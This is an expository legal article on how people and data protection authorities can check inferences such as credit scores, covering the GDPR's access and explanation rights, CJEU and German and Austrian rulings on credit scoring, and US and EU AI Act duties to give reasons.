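# Whether people and data protection authorities can verify how inferences are computed from personal data

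## What checking an inference involves

Banks, advertisers and public offices use the data they hold about people to compute further information about them, called inferences. A credit agency uses someone's repayment history to calculate a score that estimates the chance that she will repay her next loan. An advertising company files her under "interested in running" based on the pages she has visited. A benefits office compares her claim with earlier fraudulent claims and flags it for investigation. She supplied none of these inferences herself and may not know they exist. If one of them is wrong, or was computed from data the organisation had no right to use, somebody has to be able to find that out, but it is far from settled who can.

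Much of the vocabulary comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. Its opening chapter, *General provisions*, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, called the data subject. The controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data, here the credit agency, the advertising company or the benefits office. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as her health, interests, reliability or economic situation. Every member state has a data protection authority (a "supervisory authority" in the GDPR), an independent public body that supervises controllers and enforces the law. A person can also act on her own by sending the controller an access request, a legal demand for the data it holds about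 her and related information. The controller normally has a month to answer.

The European Commission has proposed narrowing the definition of personal data. White (2026) reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the current definition, but the European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

### Supplied data and inferred data

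The EU's data protection authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, distinguish three kinds of data in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017): data that people provide, such as answers to a questionnaire; data that a controller observes, such as locations from a phone app; and data that a controller derives or infers, such as a credit score. In *Tell me something new* (2024), the legal scholars Custers and Vrabec sort personal data by how it was obtained. If a woman tells a shop her date of birth, the shop has obtained it directly. If the shop passes it to a second company, that company has obtained it indirectly. If either of them works out her age from it, the age is inferred data, though the same number would not be an inference if she had entered it herself. Custers and Vrabec add a fourth type, the categories and profiles into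 which controllers sort people, which are more like overall labels than single facts.

Anyone can check an age against a date of birth, but most inferences that matter are harder to check because they depend on a model, which is a rule that turns data about a person into a result. Each item of data the model uses, such as the number of years at an address, is called a feature. Someone can write a model by hand, but usually statistical software fits it to the records of many people whose outcomes the organisation already has. The Article 29 Working Party describes profiling as collecting data, searching it for correlations, then applying a correlation to an individual. In an example from Custers and Vrabec, the statement that 55% of teenagers are gamers becomes personal data only when somebody applies it to John, a teenager, as a 55% probability that he is a gamer. Checking what a company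 holds about John therefore involves data about many other teenagers as well as data about him.

### Five meanings of "verify"

Under recital 63 of the GDPR (EUR-Lex), people should have access to their data so that they can be aware of the processing and "verify" its lawfulness. A recital explains a law's purpose but is not binding by itself. Lawfulness is only one of at least five things a person might want to verify, and using the same word for all of them causes a good deal of confusion.

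An input check establishes whether the data used in the computation was correct. A procedure check establishes whether the procedure the controller describes is the one it applied to this person. A soundness check establishes whether the inference is true, or at least statistically justified. A lawfulness check establishes whether the data, the purpose and the legal basis (such as consent or a contract) were lawful. A preference check compares the use of the data with the person's consent, objections or privacy settings. The last two overlap, since a controller that ignores an objection often breaks the law as well. Apart from that overlap, passing one check is very little evidence of passing another.

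### An invented credit score

A small made-up example makes the difference easier to see. Suppose that a lender publishes this formula and accepts anyone who scores 600 or more:

score = 500 + 10 × (years at the current address) + 20 × (years since opening the oldest account) − 150 × (number of open defaults)

An open default is a debt that the borrower has failed to repay and still owes. An applicant has lived at her address for 3 years, opened her oldest account 4 years ago and has no default. Her score should be 500 + 30 + 80 = 610, and she should get the loan.

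Suppose another person's unpaid debt has been added to her file by mistake. Her score drops by 150 to 460 and the lender refuses her. An input check catches this error, and she is the best person to carry it out. She makes an access request, sees "open defaults: 1" and knows that it is false without needing the formula. An authority could look at the same file and miss the error, because the entry looks like any other default until somebody asks her or the supposed creditor.

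Suppose instead that her file is correct, but the lender's software awards 5 points per year at the address rather than the 10 in the published formula. She gets 500 + 15 + 80 = 595 and misses the loan by five points. Reading her file won't reveal the fault, because the file contains no errors. Only a procedure check catches it, and for that she needs the formula, the values the lender used for her and her exact score. She can then redo the sum and see that her score should have been 610.

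Even so, she learns only that something is wrong, because a lender that gave the correct 10 points per address year but 16.25 points per account year would also arrive at 595. A group of applicants can find the fault by comparing scores. If a second applicant with 3 address years and 5 account years scores 615, an account year is worth 20 points. If a third with 4 of each scores 600, an address year is worth 5. This works because the formula only adds points and the three applicants are willing to share their financial details.

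An authority or a court's expert can check an inference more directly by reading the program or running it on test cases, provided it is the same program that scored the applicant. Article 58 of the GDPR entitles authorities to all the information they need for their tasks. In the dispute that led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a court-appointed expert wanted the person concerned to have the formula, her own input values and a list of scores produced by the same rule.

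If the lender publishes no formula and tells the applicant only that "address and account history count", she cannot tell whether the software worked properly, awarded 5 points instead of 10, or used a file that contains a stranger's debt. The statement is true in all three cases, so she would receive the same letter. Adding "and defaults" would help only slightly, since she still would not learn that the lender has a default on record for her.

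Counterfactual explanations are more informative and also leave the formula undisclosed. They state how the result would have differed had some of a person's data been different. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells him that he would have got it if he earned £45,000. All other variables stay constant, and ideally the change is as small as possible. They also recommend offering several counterfactuals, because the smallest change is not always the most useful.

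A good counterfactual would reveal the false default to the applicant: "with no open default you would have scored 610". But the lender could just as truthfully write that she would have passed if her oldest account had been 11 years old instead of 4, since seven more years would add 140 points and raise her score from 460 to 600. The false default would then stay hidden. A counterfactual also doesn't expose a wrong weight on its own. "With four years at your address you would have passed" correctly describes the faulty software. It looks suspicious only to someone who has the published formula and notices that one extra year added 5 points instead of 10.

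Many people affected by the fault would never check their scores. For example, an applicant with ten years at the address and a ten-year-old account should score 800 but gets 750, and receives the loan either way. Complaints will come mostly from people close to the pass mark, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of how many scores are wrong.

### Checks that a recalculation cannot replace

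The checks so far don't test the formula itself. Even if the lender has the right data, applies the right weights and gets 610, that doesn't show whether people with 610 points tend to repay.

A loan applicant cannot tell from her own experience whether her score is accurate. The Article 29 Working Party gives the example of a doctor's computer system that places a patient in the group most likely to get heart disease. Even if he never gets it, the profile was not necessarily inaccurate, because it stated only that he was more likely to, which may have been statistically correct. Under the guidelines, he can still add a supplementary statement, perhaps with the result of a more thorough examination on a better system. Custers and Vrabec go further and argue that predictions cannot be verified once made, because they are probabilistic. That is nearly always right for a single person but too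 strong for a large group. If a lender expects 95 of every 100 borrowers with scores around 610 to repay, and only 80 do, the score is misleading for that group, whatever any one borrower does.

Checking soundness this way requires the scores and later repayments of many people. The lender has those records, and an authority or a court's expert could demand them, but an applicant who makes an access request gets only her own. The records are also incomplete, because nobody finds out how refused applicants would have repaid. Recital 71 of the GDPR addresses soundness by calling on controllers to use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures for profiling and to correct factors that make personal data inaccurate.

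Sources disagree about how much of this a person can enforce. The Article 29 Working Party takes the right to have data corrected to cover both the input data and the "output data", meaning the profile or score. Custers and Vrabec conclude that this right under the GDPR covers neither inferred data nor profiles. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, call inferences "economy class" personal data. On their reading of the European case law up to then, people have some control over how controllers collect and process their data but very little over how controllers evaluate it. They propose that, before drawing high-risk inferences, a controller should have to justify the choice of data, the relevance of the inference to its purpose and the reliability of the method, and that people should be able to challenge unreasonable inferences afterwards. An advantage of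 this proposal is that the controller, which holds the evidence, would have to do the work. It would also be a new right, which suggests that existing rights do little to ensure that inferences are sound.

Recalculating a score does not show whether the inference was lawful. Suppose the lender bought the applicant's address history from a delivery firm, which had collected it to deliver her parcels. Recalculating the score would still give 610. The Article 29 Working Party discusses a similar case, in which an app collects users' locations to show them nearby restaurants, then sends them pizza advertisements because it has inferred that they get home late. The second use may be incompatible with the first and so require consent. Some inferences also need a special justification because of what they reveal, as when a company infers someone's state of health from her food shopping.

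Checking lawfulness requires knowing where the data came from, why the original holder collected it and which legal basis the controller now relies on. The applicant can ask for part of this in an access request. An authority can also demand the controller's internal records of its processing and rule on whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one, although a court may later disagree.

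A preference check requires a record of how the data was used. Under recital 70, a person may object at any time, free of charge, to the use of her data for direct marketing, including any related profiling. According to the Article 29 Working Party, the controller must then comply without questioning her reasons. If our applicant objects in March and the lender uses her score in April to decide who receives an offer for a second loan, neither her file nor the formula will show it. She would need a log of how the lender used the score after she objected. Receiving no offer is weak evidence that the lender complied, because it may have used her score to exclude her. An authority could compare the list of objections with the data used in each marketing campaign, but it would have to trust that the lender had handed over the data for every campaign.

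### Why the question is disputed

Controllers object to disclosing their formulas because they are trade secrets and because people who know them will game the score. Custers and Vrabec note that companies fear reverse engineering even from the release of profiles. This fear has some basis, since three applicants comparing scores were enough to recover two weights of the invented formula. Recital 63 protects trade secrets, but this protection should not lead to a refusal of all information. Other people's data is a separate obstacle, because the repayment records that would show whether a score is sound belong to borrowers who also have privacy rights. Finally, a formula with three weights fits in a letter, but a modern model may, as Wachter and colleagues point out, consist of millions of interdependent variables, which are extremely hard to explain to a layperson in a form she can reason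 about.

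## What European courts say a person may check

European courts have ruled on whether trade secrets or other people's privacy justify keeping a formula from the person it scores. Most of these rulings came from disputes about credit, and they depend on a few sentences of the GDPR.

### The rules on access and automated decisions

Article 15 gives a person the right to access the data that a controller holds about her, whatever the controller does with them. The controller must also tell her, among other things, the purposes of the processing, the recipients and, if it got the data elsewhere, whatever it knows about their source. Under point (h), it must tell her whether it makes automated decisions and what consequences they are meant to have for her, and give her "meaningful information about the logic involved".

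Point (h) refers to Article 22, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71 gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. Article 22 allows such decisions if a contract requires them, if a statute with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the controller relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand that a human intervene, and she can give her point of view and contest the decision.

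Under Article 15(4) of the GDPR, a person's right to a copy of their data must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others. Recital 63 lists trade secrets among those rights.

Most of these rights are older than the GDPR. The Data Protection Directive of 1995 already gave people a right to know the logic of automatic processing, at least where it led to automated decisions. The GDPR added that the information about this logic must be meaningful. Recital 41 of the Directive said that the right of access lets people verify both the accuracy of their data and the lawfulness of the processing, whereas recital 63 of the GDPR mentions only lawfulness. This has made little difference, because the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) still holds that access must let people check that their data is correct.

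Both laws say that a controller must explain the logic "at least" when it makes automated decisions. This leaves open whether it must also explain a score that has not yet led to a decision. German and Austrian courts have been considering this question for much of the past two years.

### Are assessments personal data?

A person has a right of access only to personal data, so an early question was whether somebody's assessment of her counts as data about her. The CJEU gave its first major answer in *YS and Others* (2014). Applicants for Dutch residence permits had asked for the internal notes in which case officers explained their draft decisions. Each note set out facts about the applicant, such as name, nationality and religion, followed by a legal analysis. The CJEU held that the facts were personal data but the analysis was not. The judges reasoned that an applicant cannot check the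 accuracy of a legal analysis and have it corrected as she can with her date of birth. They also reasoned that giving her access to the analysis would amount to a right to see administrative documents, which data protection law does not provide.

Three years later, in *Nowak* (2017), the CJEU took a more generous view, holding that personal data includes opinions and assessments if they relate to the person by their content, purpose or effect. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. Both his answers and the examiner's comments qualified as his personal data. He could not use data protection law to correct his wrong answers or get a better mark, but he could have complained if the examiners had mixed up two candidates' scripts or if the written comments did not accurately record what the examiner thought.

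For a credit score, those two complaints correspond to an input check (whether the score was based on the right person's file) and something close to a procedure check (whether the recorded score is the one the assessment produced). Data protection law gave Nowak no claim that the examiner had judged him badly, which would have been the equivalent of a soundness check.

Wachter and Mittelstadt base much of their argument for a right to reasonable inferences on these two judgments. They argue that the CJEU leaves the quality of an assessment to other areas of law. That was tolerable for the Dutch applicants, who could appeal if refused a permit, and for Nowak, whose institute had its own rules on appeals. But an advertising company that labels someone "financially vulnerable" has no appeals procedure, and often no other law requires one.

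One reply is that *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* makes too much of *YS*. A case officer's legal reasoning is a poor model for a credit score, which is a number attached to a named person and sold to a lender, and such a number is clearly personal data under *Nowak*. The case law has also changed since the paper was written. In *Másdi* (2024), the CJEU held that Article 14 of the GDPR covers data a controller generates itself, so the controller may have to inform people about it without waiting for a request. Custers and Vrabec's view that nobody can verify a prediction suggests a different objection, that a court would have no standard for calling an inference unreasonable. The paper's proposal partly avoids this problem because it would require the controller to show in advance that its method is reliable for people in general. How reliable the method would have to be is still a hard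 question, which neither *Nowak* nor *Másdi* helps to answer. The newer cases have improved people's access to inferences much more than their power to dispute them.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The CJEU has dealt most fully with what a person may check in a case from Austria. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, known in the proceedings as CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by a company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that its trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had. According to the CJEU, it had told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had been "given equal weighting".

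In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found this inadequate and gave the company two weeks to provide meaningful information or properly justify its refusal. The company did neither. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment, but the city declined, saying the company had already done enough, although it had disclosed nothing new. CK then took the city to Vienna's administrative court.

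In its reference to the CJEU, the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022) considered it highly probable that the little the company had told CK was untrue. The company had stated that its automated rating gave her particularly high creditworthiness, but the phone operator had concluded the opposite from the rating it received.

The court also had a practical problem, because "meaningful information" was too vague for an enforcement order. Under Austrian law, such an order must leave no doubt about what the debtor has to do, since he may be fined daily if he fails to do it. The court therefore appointed a university professor as its expert, and he concluded that officials and CK could check the company's compliance only if it disclosed the calculation itself.

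According to his list, CK should receive the data the company had used about her, the mathematical formula that produced her rating, and the number it had assigned to each of her characteristics, such as her age, address and sex. She should also see the neighbouring bands. For example, if a formula gives 30 points to everyone who has lived at an address for three to five years, she should know where that band begins and ends and how many points people in the next band get. She could then tell whether a one-year mistake in her file had reduced her points.

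All of that would still have come from a company the court did not believe. As the invented lender showed earlier, many different formulas can produce the same score, so a controller could make up one that fits. According to Advocate General Richard de la Tour's (2024) opinion on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the expert therefore also wanted full information on at least 25 comparable cases involving other people, from around the same time and all calculated by the same rule. A false formula would have to fit all of them. The expert wanted the cases "non-anonymised", presumably because anonymous cases are easy to invent.

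This was a serious design for checking the procedure, but it would have shown CK the credit data of 25 strangers. The Vienna court therefore suggested that the company might show the other people's data, and any genuine trade secrets, only to an authority or a court, which would independently test whether the company's account was true. The Vienna court recognised that CK would then lack the detail she needed to test the account and contest the decision herself.

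The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether information is "meaningful" only if it is extensive enough for the person to check whether it is accurate and the decision was really based on what the controller told her. If she could not check this, the court argued, the right of access would be useless, because any controller could give incorrect information.

### The answer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

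In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the CJEU merged that question with two others and reworded them, rather than answering it yes or no. The reworded question was whether a person may demand an exhaustive explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The CJEU ruled that she may demand an explanation of them, but it left the word "exhaustive" out of the ruling.

The judges reached this result by comparing language versions of the GDPR and considering what the explanation is for. They held that it mainly serves to let the person exercise her rights under Article 22(3), because nobody can sensibly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. They called this a genuine right to an explanation, which settled a long argument among lawyers about whether the GDPR contained one.

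Under paragraphs 59 to 62, the explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The person must be able to understand which of her data the controller used. The controller must explain the calculation even if it is complex. In a case like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

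The judges rejected the formula as insufficient because a layperson would not understand it. This objection is odd because the expert wanted the formula so that somebody could test the explanation, and CK could have taken it to a statistician. The judgment does not forbid a controller from disclosing a formula alongside a readable explanation, but it quotes the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, under which a controller does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. A controller therefore has a reasonable argument for disclosing only counterfactuals, although counterfactuals can leave faults undetected.

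CK benefits more from the words "actually applied", because a description of how the scoring system works in general, or is supposed to work, does not meet the standard. The CJEU also addressed the contradiction between her good rating and the phone operator's refusal. If the company did not give her the profile it made for the operator, she is entitled to it. If that profile differs from the result the company reported to her, the company must explain how it produced the profile.

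But CK noticed the contradiction only because the two ratings were so far apart. Had the company reported a mediocre rating and an equally false account of how it arose, she would have had no contradiction to cite. The ruling makes a false explanation unlawful but gives her no way to recognise one. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The Vienna court had also asked for a way to establish that the explanation was true.

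### Closed review

The rest of the judgment concerns a provision of Austrian law that generally excluded access when it would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR precludes such a provision, because the competing interests must be balanced case by case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

Instead of the blanket exclusion, the judges required closed review. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which inspects it without showing it to the person. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides whether the person gets all of it or only part. They took this method from *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), a Swedish construction dispute in which one side wanted the other's staff register as evidence.

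This means the controller can no longer decide alone what counts as its secret. Dun & Bradstreet had only asserted that its algorithm was confidential, and until then that had worked well. The GDPR also binds the staff of data protection authorities to professional secrecy, which makes it harder for a company to argue that even they must not see its secrets.

The closed review that the CJEU requires is narrower than the one the Vienna court proposed. The Vienna court wanted someone to examine the protected material and establish whether the company's explanation was true, whereas the CJEU requires someone to examine it to determine "the extent of the data subject's right of access". An official could comply by reading the formula, concluding that it is a trade secret and approving a summary, without running CK's data through the formula. The judgment does not prevent a more thorough inspection,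 and authorities have wide powers to demand information, but the judgment does not require one.

### Who gets which check

The ruling gives people the broadest rights over inputs. A person can see the data that went into her score and correct it, even if no automated decision was made, because this follows from the opening words of Article 15 rather than from the disputed point (h).

A person's ability to check the method is weaker. She has a right to a truthful account of it, but in most cases only an authority or a court could confirm that the account is truthful. Whether they do so depends on their own initiative or on how hard she presses them.

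The judgment does not address whether an inference is sound. CK could learn that living in a certain district had lowered her score, but not whether people in that district pay their phone bills less often. Her lawyers could try to raise this when contesting the decision under Article 22(3), but the judges did not say what a controller must then prove.

The CJEU repeats that the right of access exists partly so that people can ensure that processing is lawful, and the controller's duty to name its purposes and sources helps them do so. The Vienna court had also asked whether CK should learn where the parameters of the calculation came from, but the CJEU did not answer this separately. On preferences, the judgment mentions the right to object only as one of the rights that access supports. *Pankki S* (2023) is a more useful precedent because it entitled a person to something close to the log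 that a preference check requires. A Finnish bank's customer wanted to know who had looked at his records, and the CJEU held that he could learn when and why the bank's staff had consulted his data, but not normally the employees' names.

### What happened in Austria

The case went back to the Vienna court, which still had to specify what the company must disclose. No follow-up decision appears to have been published by early December 2026, more than seven years after CK won her first judgment. People outside the proceedings therefore cannot tell whether she saw the formula or whether the judges accepted a few counterfactuals instead.

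Two weeks after the ruling, the Austrian data protection authority wrote to the trade association for financial services that it would now apply a high standard to explanations of scoring (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). A general description of how scoring works would probably not be enough, and the explanation had to refer to the individual's own case. Companies that claimed trade secrets would have to disclose them to the authority. The authority also reminded companies that it could impose fines.

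Later that year the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) decided a complaint that the campaign group noyb had brought for a customer against the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier. It found that the agency's scoring had breached Article 22(1) and ordered a full explanation within four weeks. The order applied the CJEU's abstract standard to the customer's case, but it did not make the explanation any easier to test.

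### When a score counts as a decision

All of these rights to an explanation apply only when there is an automated decision, and credit agencies have long maintained that they do not make any. They say that they only supply a probability and that the bank decides. An applicant who asked the bank why it refused her would be told that the reason was the agency's score, and the agency would say that it had not made the decision.

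The CJEU dealt with this in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a case about Germany's largest credit agency. A woman turned down by a lender asked SCHUFA for her data and an explanation of her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of the method but kept the weighting secret. According to the scholarly note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, the administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked whether Article 22(1) applies to an agency that only passes a probability value to someone else. As Richard de la Tour summarises the ruling, calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The judges said there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the bank would usually be unable to explain a method it did not know and the agency would not have to explain it.

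The test made SCHUFA responsible, but applicants must now show that the bank drew strongly on the score. This is hard for a rejected customer, who has no access to the bank's internal rules.

German appeal courts often took a strict view. In *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), the Nuremberg appeal court (OLG Nürnberg) held that a mere possibility or abstract danger that a score had influenced a decision was not enough. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, takes the same position. In April 2019 a mail-order company requested a man's score from a credit agency, and two years later he asked the agency to explain it. The company's system could automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments to customers with poor scores, and a lower court thought this made the score important enough to require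 an explanation. The agency objected that it should not have to explain a score merely because it might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to a decision. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned the lower court's ruling in June because nobody had established that the company had taken any concrete decision about this man.

The Austrian reading fits the structure of Article 22, which is about decisions. But it gives little weight to the words "at least" in Article 15(1)(h), and it awkwardly requires the man to know how the score affected him before he may learn how it was calculated. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the CJEU did not need to decide whether this reading is correct, because the phone operator had clearly refused CK a contract.

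### The German judgments of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice, its highest civil court, decided four cases against SCHUFA on this question. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that the claimants complained that the scoring was opaque and that SCHUFA had given them too little information about it. The court of appeal in Dresden had largely agreed with them. SCHUFA won all four appeals, but the written reasons are much less favourable to it than the result.

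Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that SCHUFA sent each claimant a letter in 2023 with their stored data and a table of every score it had passed to its customers in the previous twelve months. For each score, the table gave a date, a value, a probability that the person would pay, and risk ratings for several "data types", including past payment defaults, credit activity in the last year, the volume of credit in use, the length of the credit history, and general data such as age and number of addresses.

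That is already much more than "equal weighting". A claimant could see that her credit history, for example, had a poor rating, but not how SCHUFA had turned her records into that rating or whether it mattered more than a good rating for something else.

The judges held that she is entitled to both pieces of information if the score determined whether a bank or shop would deal with her. SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the ratings against each other. It had argued that this would reveal a protected algorithm, but the court rejected that as a general defence. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, SCHUFA could presumably still claim secrecy for a particular detail, but it would have to show that detail to the court.

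The German duty is more concrete than the European one because the explanation must include how types of data are weighted against each other, whereas the CJEU spoke of procedure and principles. This is still not enough to recalculate a score. Suppose a claimant learns that defaults count most, then the length of her credit history, then recent applications. If SCHUFA rated her history poorly although her oldest account is 20 years old, she can notice this and ask why. But she would not notice a wrong weight that left the order of importance unchanged.

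The court also made it easier to prove that a score was decisive. The lawyer Hubrig (2026) explains in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* that if SCHUFA transmits a score and the recipient rejects the applicant shortly afterwards, courts are to presume that the score caused the rejection. SCHUFA then has to show that it did not. Rijo notes that the judges named six appeal courts that had asked too much of consumers. *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026), written for a lawyers' portal, focuses on what claimants now have to set out. After these judgments, the dates of the score and the rejection will matter a great deal.

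The presumption removes much of the burden that *SCHUFA Holding* had left on applicants. But it would probably not have helped the Austrian mail-order customer, because he had been given a score but no consequence of it had been established.

According to Rijo, the judges questioned whether the right to an explanation covers the "base score", a percentage that SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. The doubt is logical, because a bank that never receives a score cannot draw strongly on it. Strangely, though, this means SCHUFA may never have to explain the score it prepares for people to look at, while the right to an explanation covers the scores it sends to companies.

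The four cases are now back before the court in Dresden, which has to establish for each score whether the transmitted value was decisive for a contract. The claimants have to rewrite two parts of their requests that the federal judges found too vague. Until the Dresden court decides, nobody knows how detailed an explanation of the weighting has to be in practice.

### A victory for whom?

Hubrig reports that SCHUFA celebrated the outcome in a press release because the consumer-friendly Dresden judgments had been overturned. SCHUFA has reason to be pleased, since it does not have to explain its weighting to people who are merely curious, and the disputed letters describe an old model that it has been replacing with a new points score since spring 2026. Its position can also be defended on principle, because the GDPR reserves its strongest protection for decisions with serious effects, and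 a score that no company has relied on has not yet led to anyone being denied a contract.

Hubrig welcomes the presumption but thinks the judgments are a change for the worse overall. She objects that people can examine how a system works only after a loan has fallen through or someone else has got the flat. She argues that this reduces access from a means of self-determination to a way of limiting damage, and that citizens should be able to examine such systems before the systems exclude them.

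Her criticism does not apply to the input check, which anyone can carry out before applying for anything. It applies fully to the procedure check, because people who have not yet applied, or who pass despite a wrong weight, cannot demand an explanation. An explanation given after a refusal may help with the next application, but the applicant has still lost the flat. Because the German rule grants the right to an explanation only after a refusal, it is poorly suited to finding faults in a scoring system early.

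### Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act

Section 37a of the German Federal Data Protection Act, a new provision on scoring, came into force on 20 November 2026, a month after the judgments. It replaces section 31, which had regulated scoring and credit reports. Legislators wanted to adapt German law to *SCHUFA Holding*. If calculating a decisive score is an automated decision, Article 22 prohibits it unless an exception applies, and a national statute can create such an exception.

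Six days later Germany's data protection authorities published their common reading of the section, the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026). They take the view that the section only creates an exception to the prohibition in Article 22(1) and does not provide a legal basis for processing the data. A credit agency therefore needs both an exception that permits the automated decision and one of the ordinary grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR, such as a contract or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own.

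Scores that do not determine a decision fall outside Article 22 and need no exception from it, but they do need a legal basis under Article 6. Subsections 2 and 3 of the new section list criteria for scoring. The Datenschutzkonferenz expects controllers to consider the policy behind these criteria when they weigh interests or assess whether they need a piece of data, even if the score is not used for an automated decision.

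This mainly helps with lawfulness checks, because an authority can now compare the data behind a score with lists in a statute. It also narrows the gap that the October judgments left, because the base score has to satisfy Article 6 even if SCHUFA never has to explain it. The exception should not weaken the right to an explanation, since Article 15(1)(h) applies to the automated decisions described in Article 22(1), and a decision that section 37a permits is still one of them. But courts can reject the interpretation in the authorities' paper, and a person who suspects that her score used a listed criterion will usually have to rely on the agency to tell her.

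## Duties to explain or publish under other laws

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before European courts considered what counts as "meaningful information". The US rules are a good test of how much an applicant can do with a short list of reasons.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must normally notify the applicant within 30 days. It must also give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It may not just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system actually scored, and they must include every principal factor, even one the applicant would find odd. The official commentary gives "age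 of automobile" as an example and adds that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied it. The lender must also disclose any credit score it used, the range of possible scores and the key factors that lowered the applicant's score. The applicant then has 60 days to ask for a free copy of her file. If she disputes an entry, the agency normally has 30 days to investigate, and it must correct or delete anything that is false or that it cannot verify. The invented applicant with a stranger's debt in her file would therefore not have to prove that she never borrowed the money. This protection is limited because the agency can "verify" the debt by asking the creditor that reported it.

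American law thus works well for checking inputs. It also sets a standard for soundness, which is rare. A lender's scoring system may count an applicant's age only if the system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", which means the lender has validated it on past applicants and revalidates it from time to time. But applicants cannot demand the validation results, so only supervisors can check whether the system meets this standard.

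### Is a list of reasons enough?

Most refused applicants want to know what to correct or improve rather than to audit a formula, and a few reasons may be enough for that. In the case of the stranger's debt, the false default lowers the applicant's score by 150 points, so it would almost certainly be the first reason in the letter, and she could dispute it the same day.

The list is much less useful for the other fault in the invented example. There, the software awards 5 points per address year instead of 10, and an applicant with 3 address years and a 4-year-old account narrowly fails. The lender now has to pick the principal reasons, and the commentary on Regulation B allows more than one method, such as comparing her points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed or with the average for all applicants.

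Suppose the lender compares her with people who just passed, who average 4 years at their address and a 4-year-old account. She is 5 points behind them on address and level on account history, so her letter gives "length of residence" as the reason. If the lender instead compares her with all applicants, who average 6 years at their address and a 9-year-old account, she is 15 points behind on address and 100 behind on account history, so the main reason becomes "length of credit history". Both letters would be lawful, though they identify different problems, and she would not learn from either that the software had halved her points. The commentary even allows the lender to write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short.

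An applicant can therefore use a list of reasons to contest a wrong fact, if the fact affected the decision enough to be listed. The applicant would need more information to contest how the lender weighted a correct fact, or to argue that people who have recently moved repay as reliably as others.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates AI systems as products, but it also gives people one right to an explanation. Under the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects which she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, and the system must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten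 zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for the Austrian social affairs ministry, reviews that list, which includes credit scoring, recruitment, exam marking, public benefits, and the pricing of life and health insurance. The credit scoring entry does not cover software that detects financial fraud.

Article 86 covers decisions taken "on the basis of" the system's output, not only the solely automated ones that Article 22 of the GDPR covers. If a loan officer actually reviews each case, the decision may fall outside Article 22 but still come under Article 86. Wendehorst and Dorffner concede that the *SCHUFA Holding* judgment removed much of the need for a separate right, but they argue that Article 86 must still reach further because legislators must have meant it to add something. That argument is not conclusive, because the European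 Parliament proposed the article six months before the judgment, which may have made it redundant. Recital 171 also narrows the right to decisions based mainly on the system's output.

The person claims the explanation from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which in a credit case is usually the bank. A bank that bought its score from an agency can explain how it used the score but not how the agency calculated it. An explanation such as "Your score was 460, we require 600, and our officer saw no reason to depart from it" is a very limited procedure check. It could still be valuable because it proves that the score decided the outcome, which rejected applicants in Germany and Austria have struggled to show. With that proof, an applicant could claim an explanation from the agency under the GDPR. Article 86 does not entitle her to a copy of her data or to evidence that the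 score is sound.

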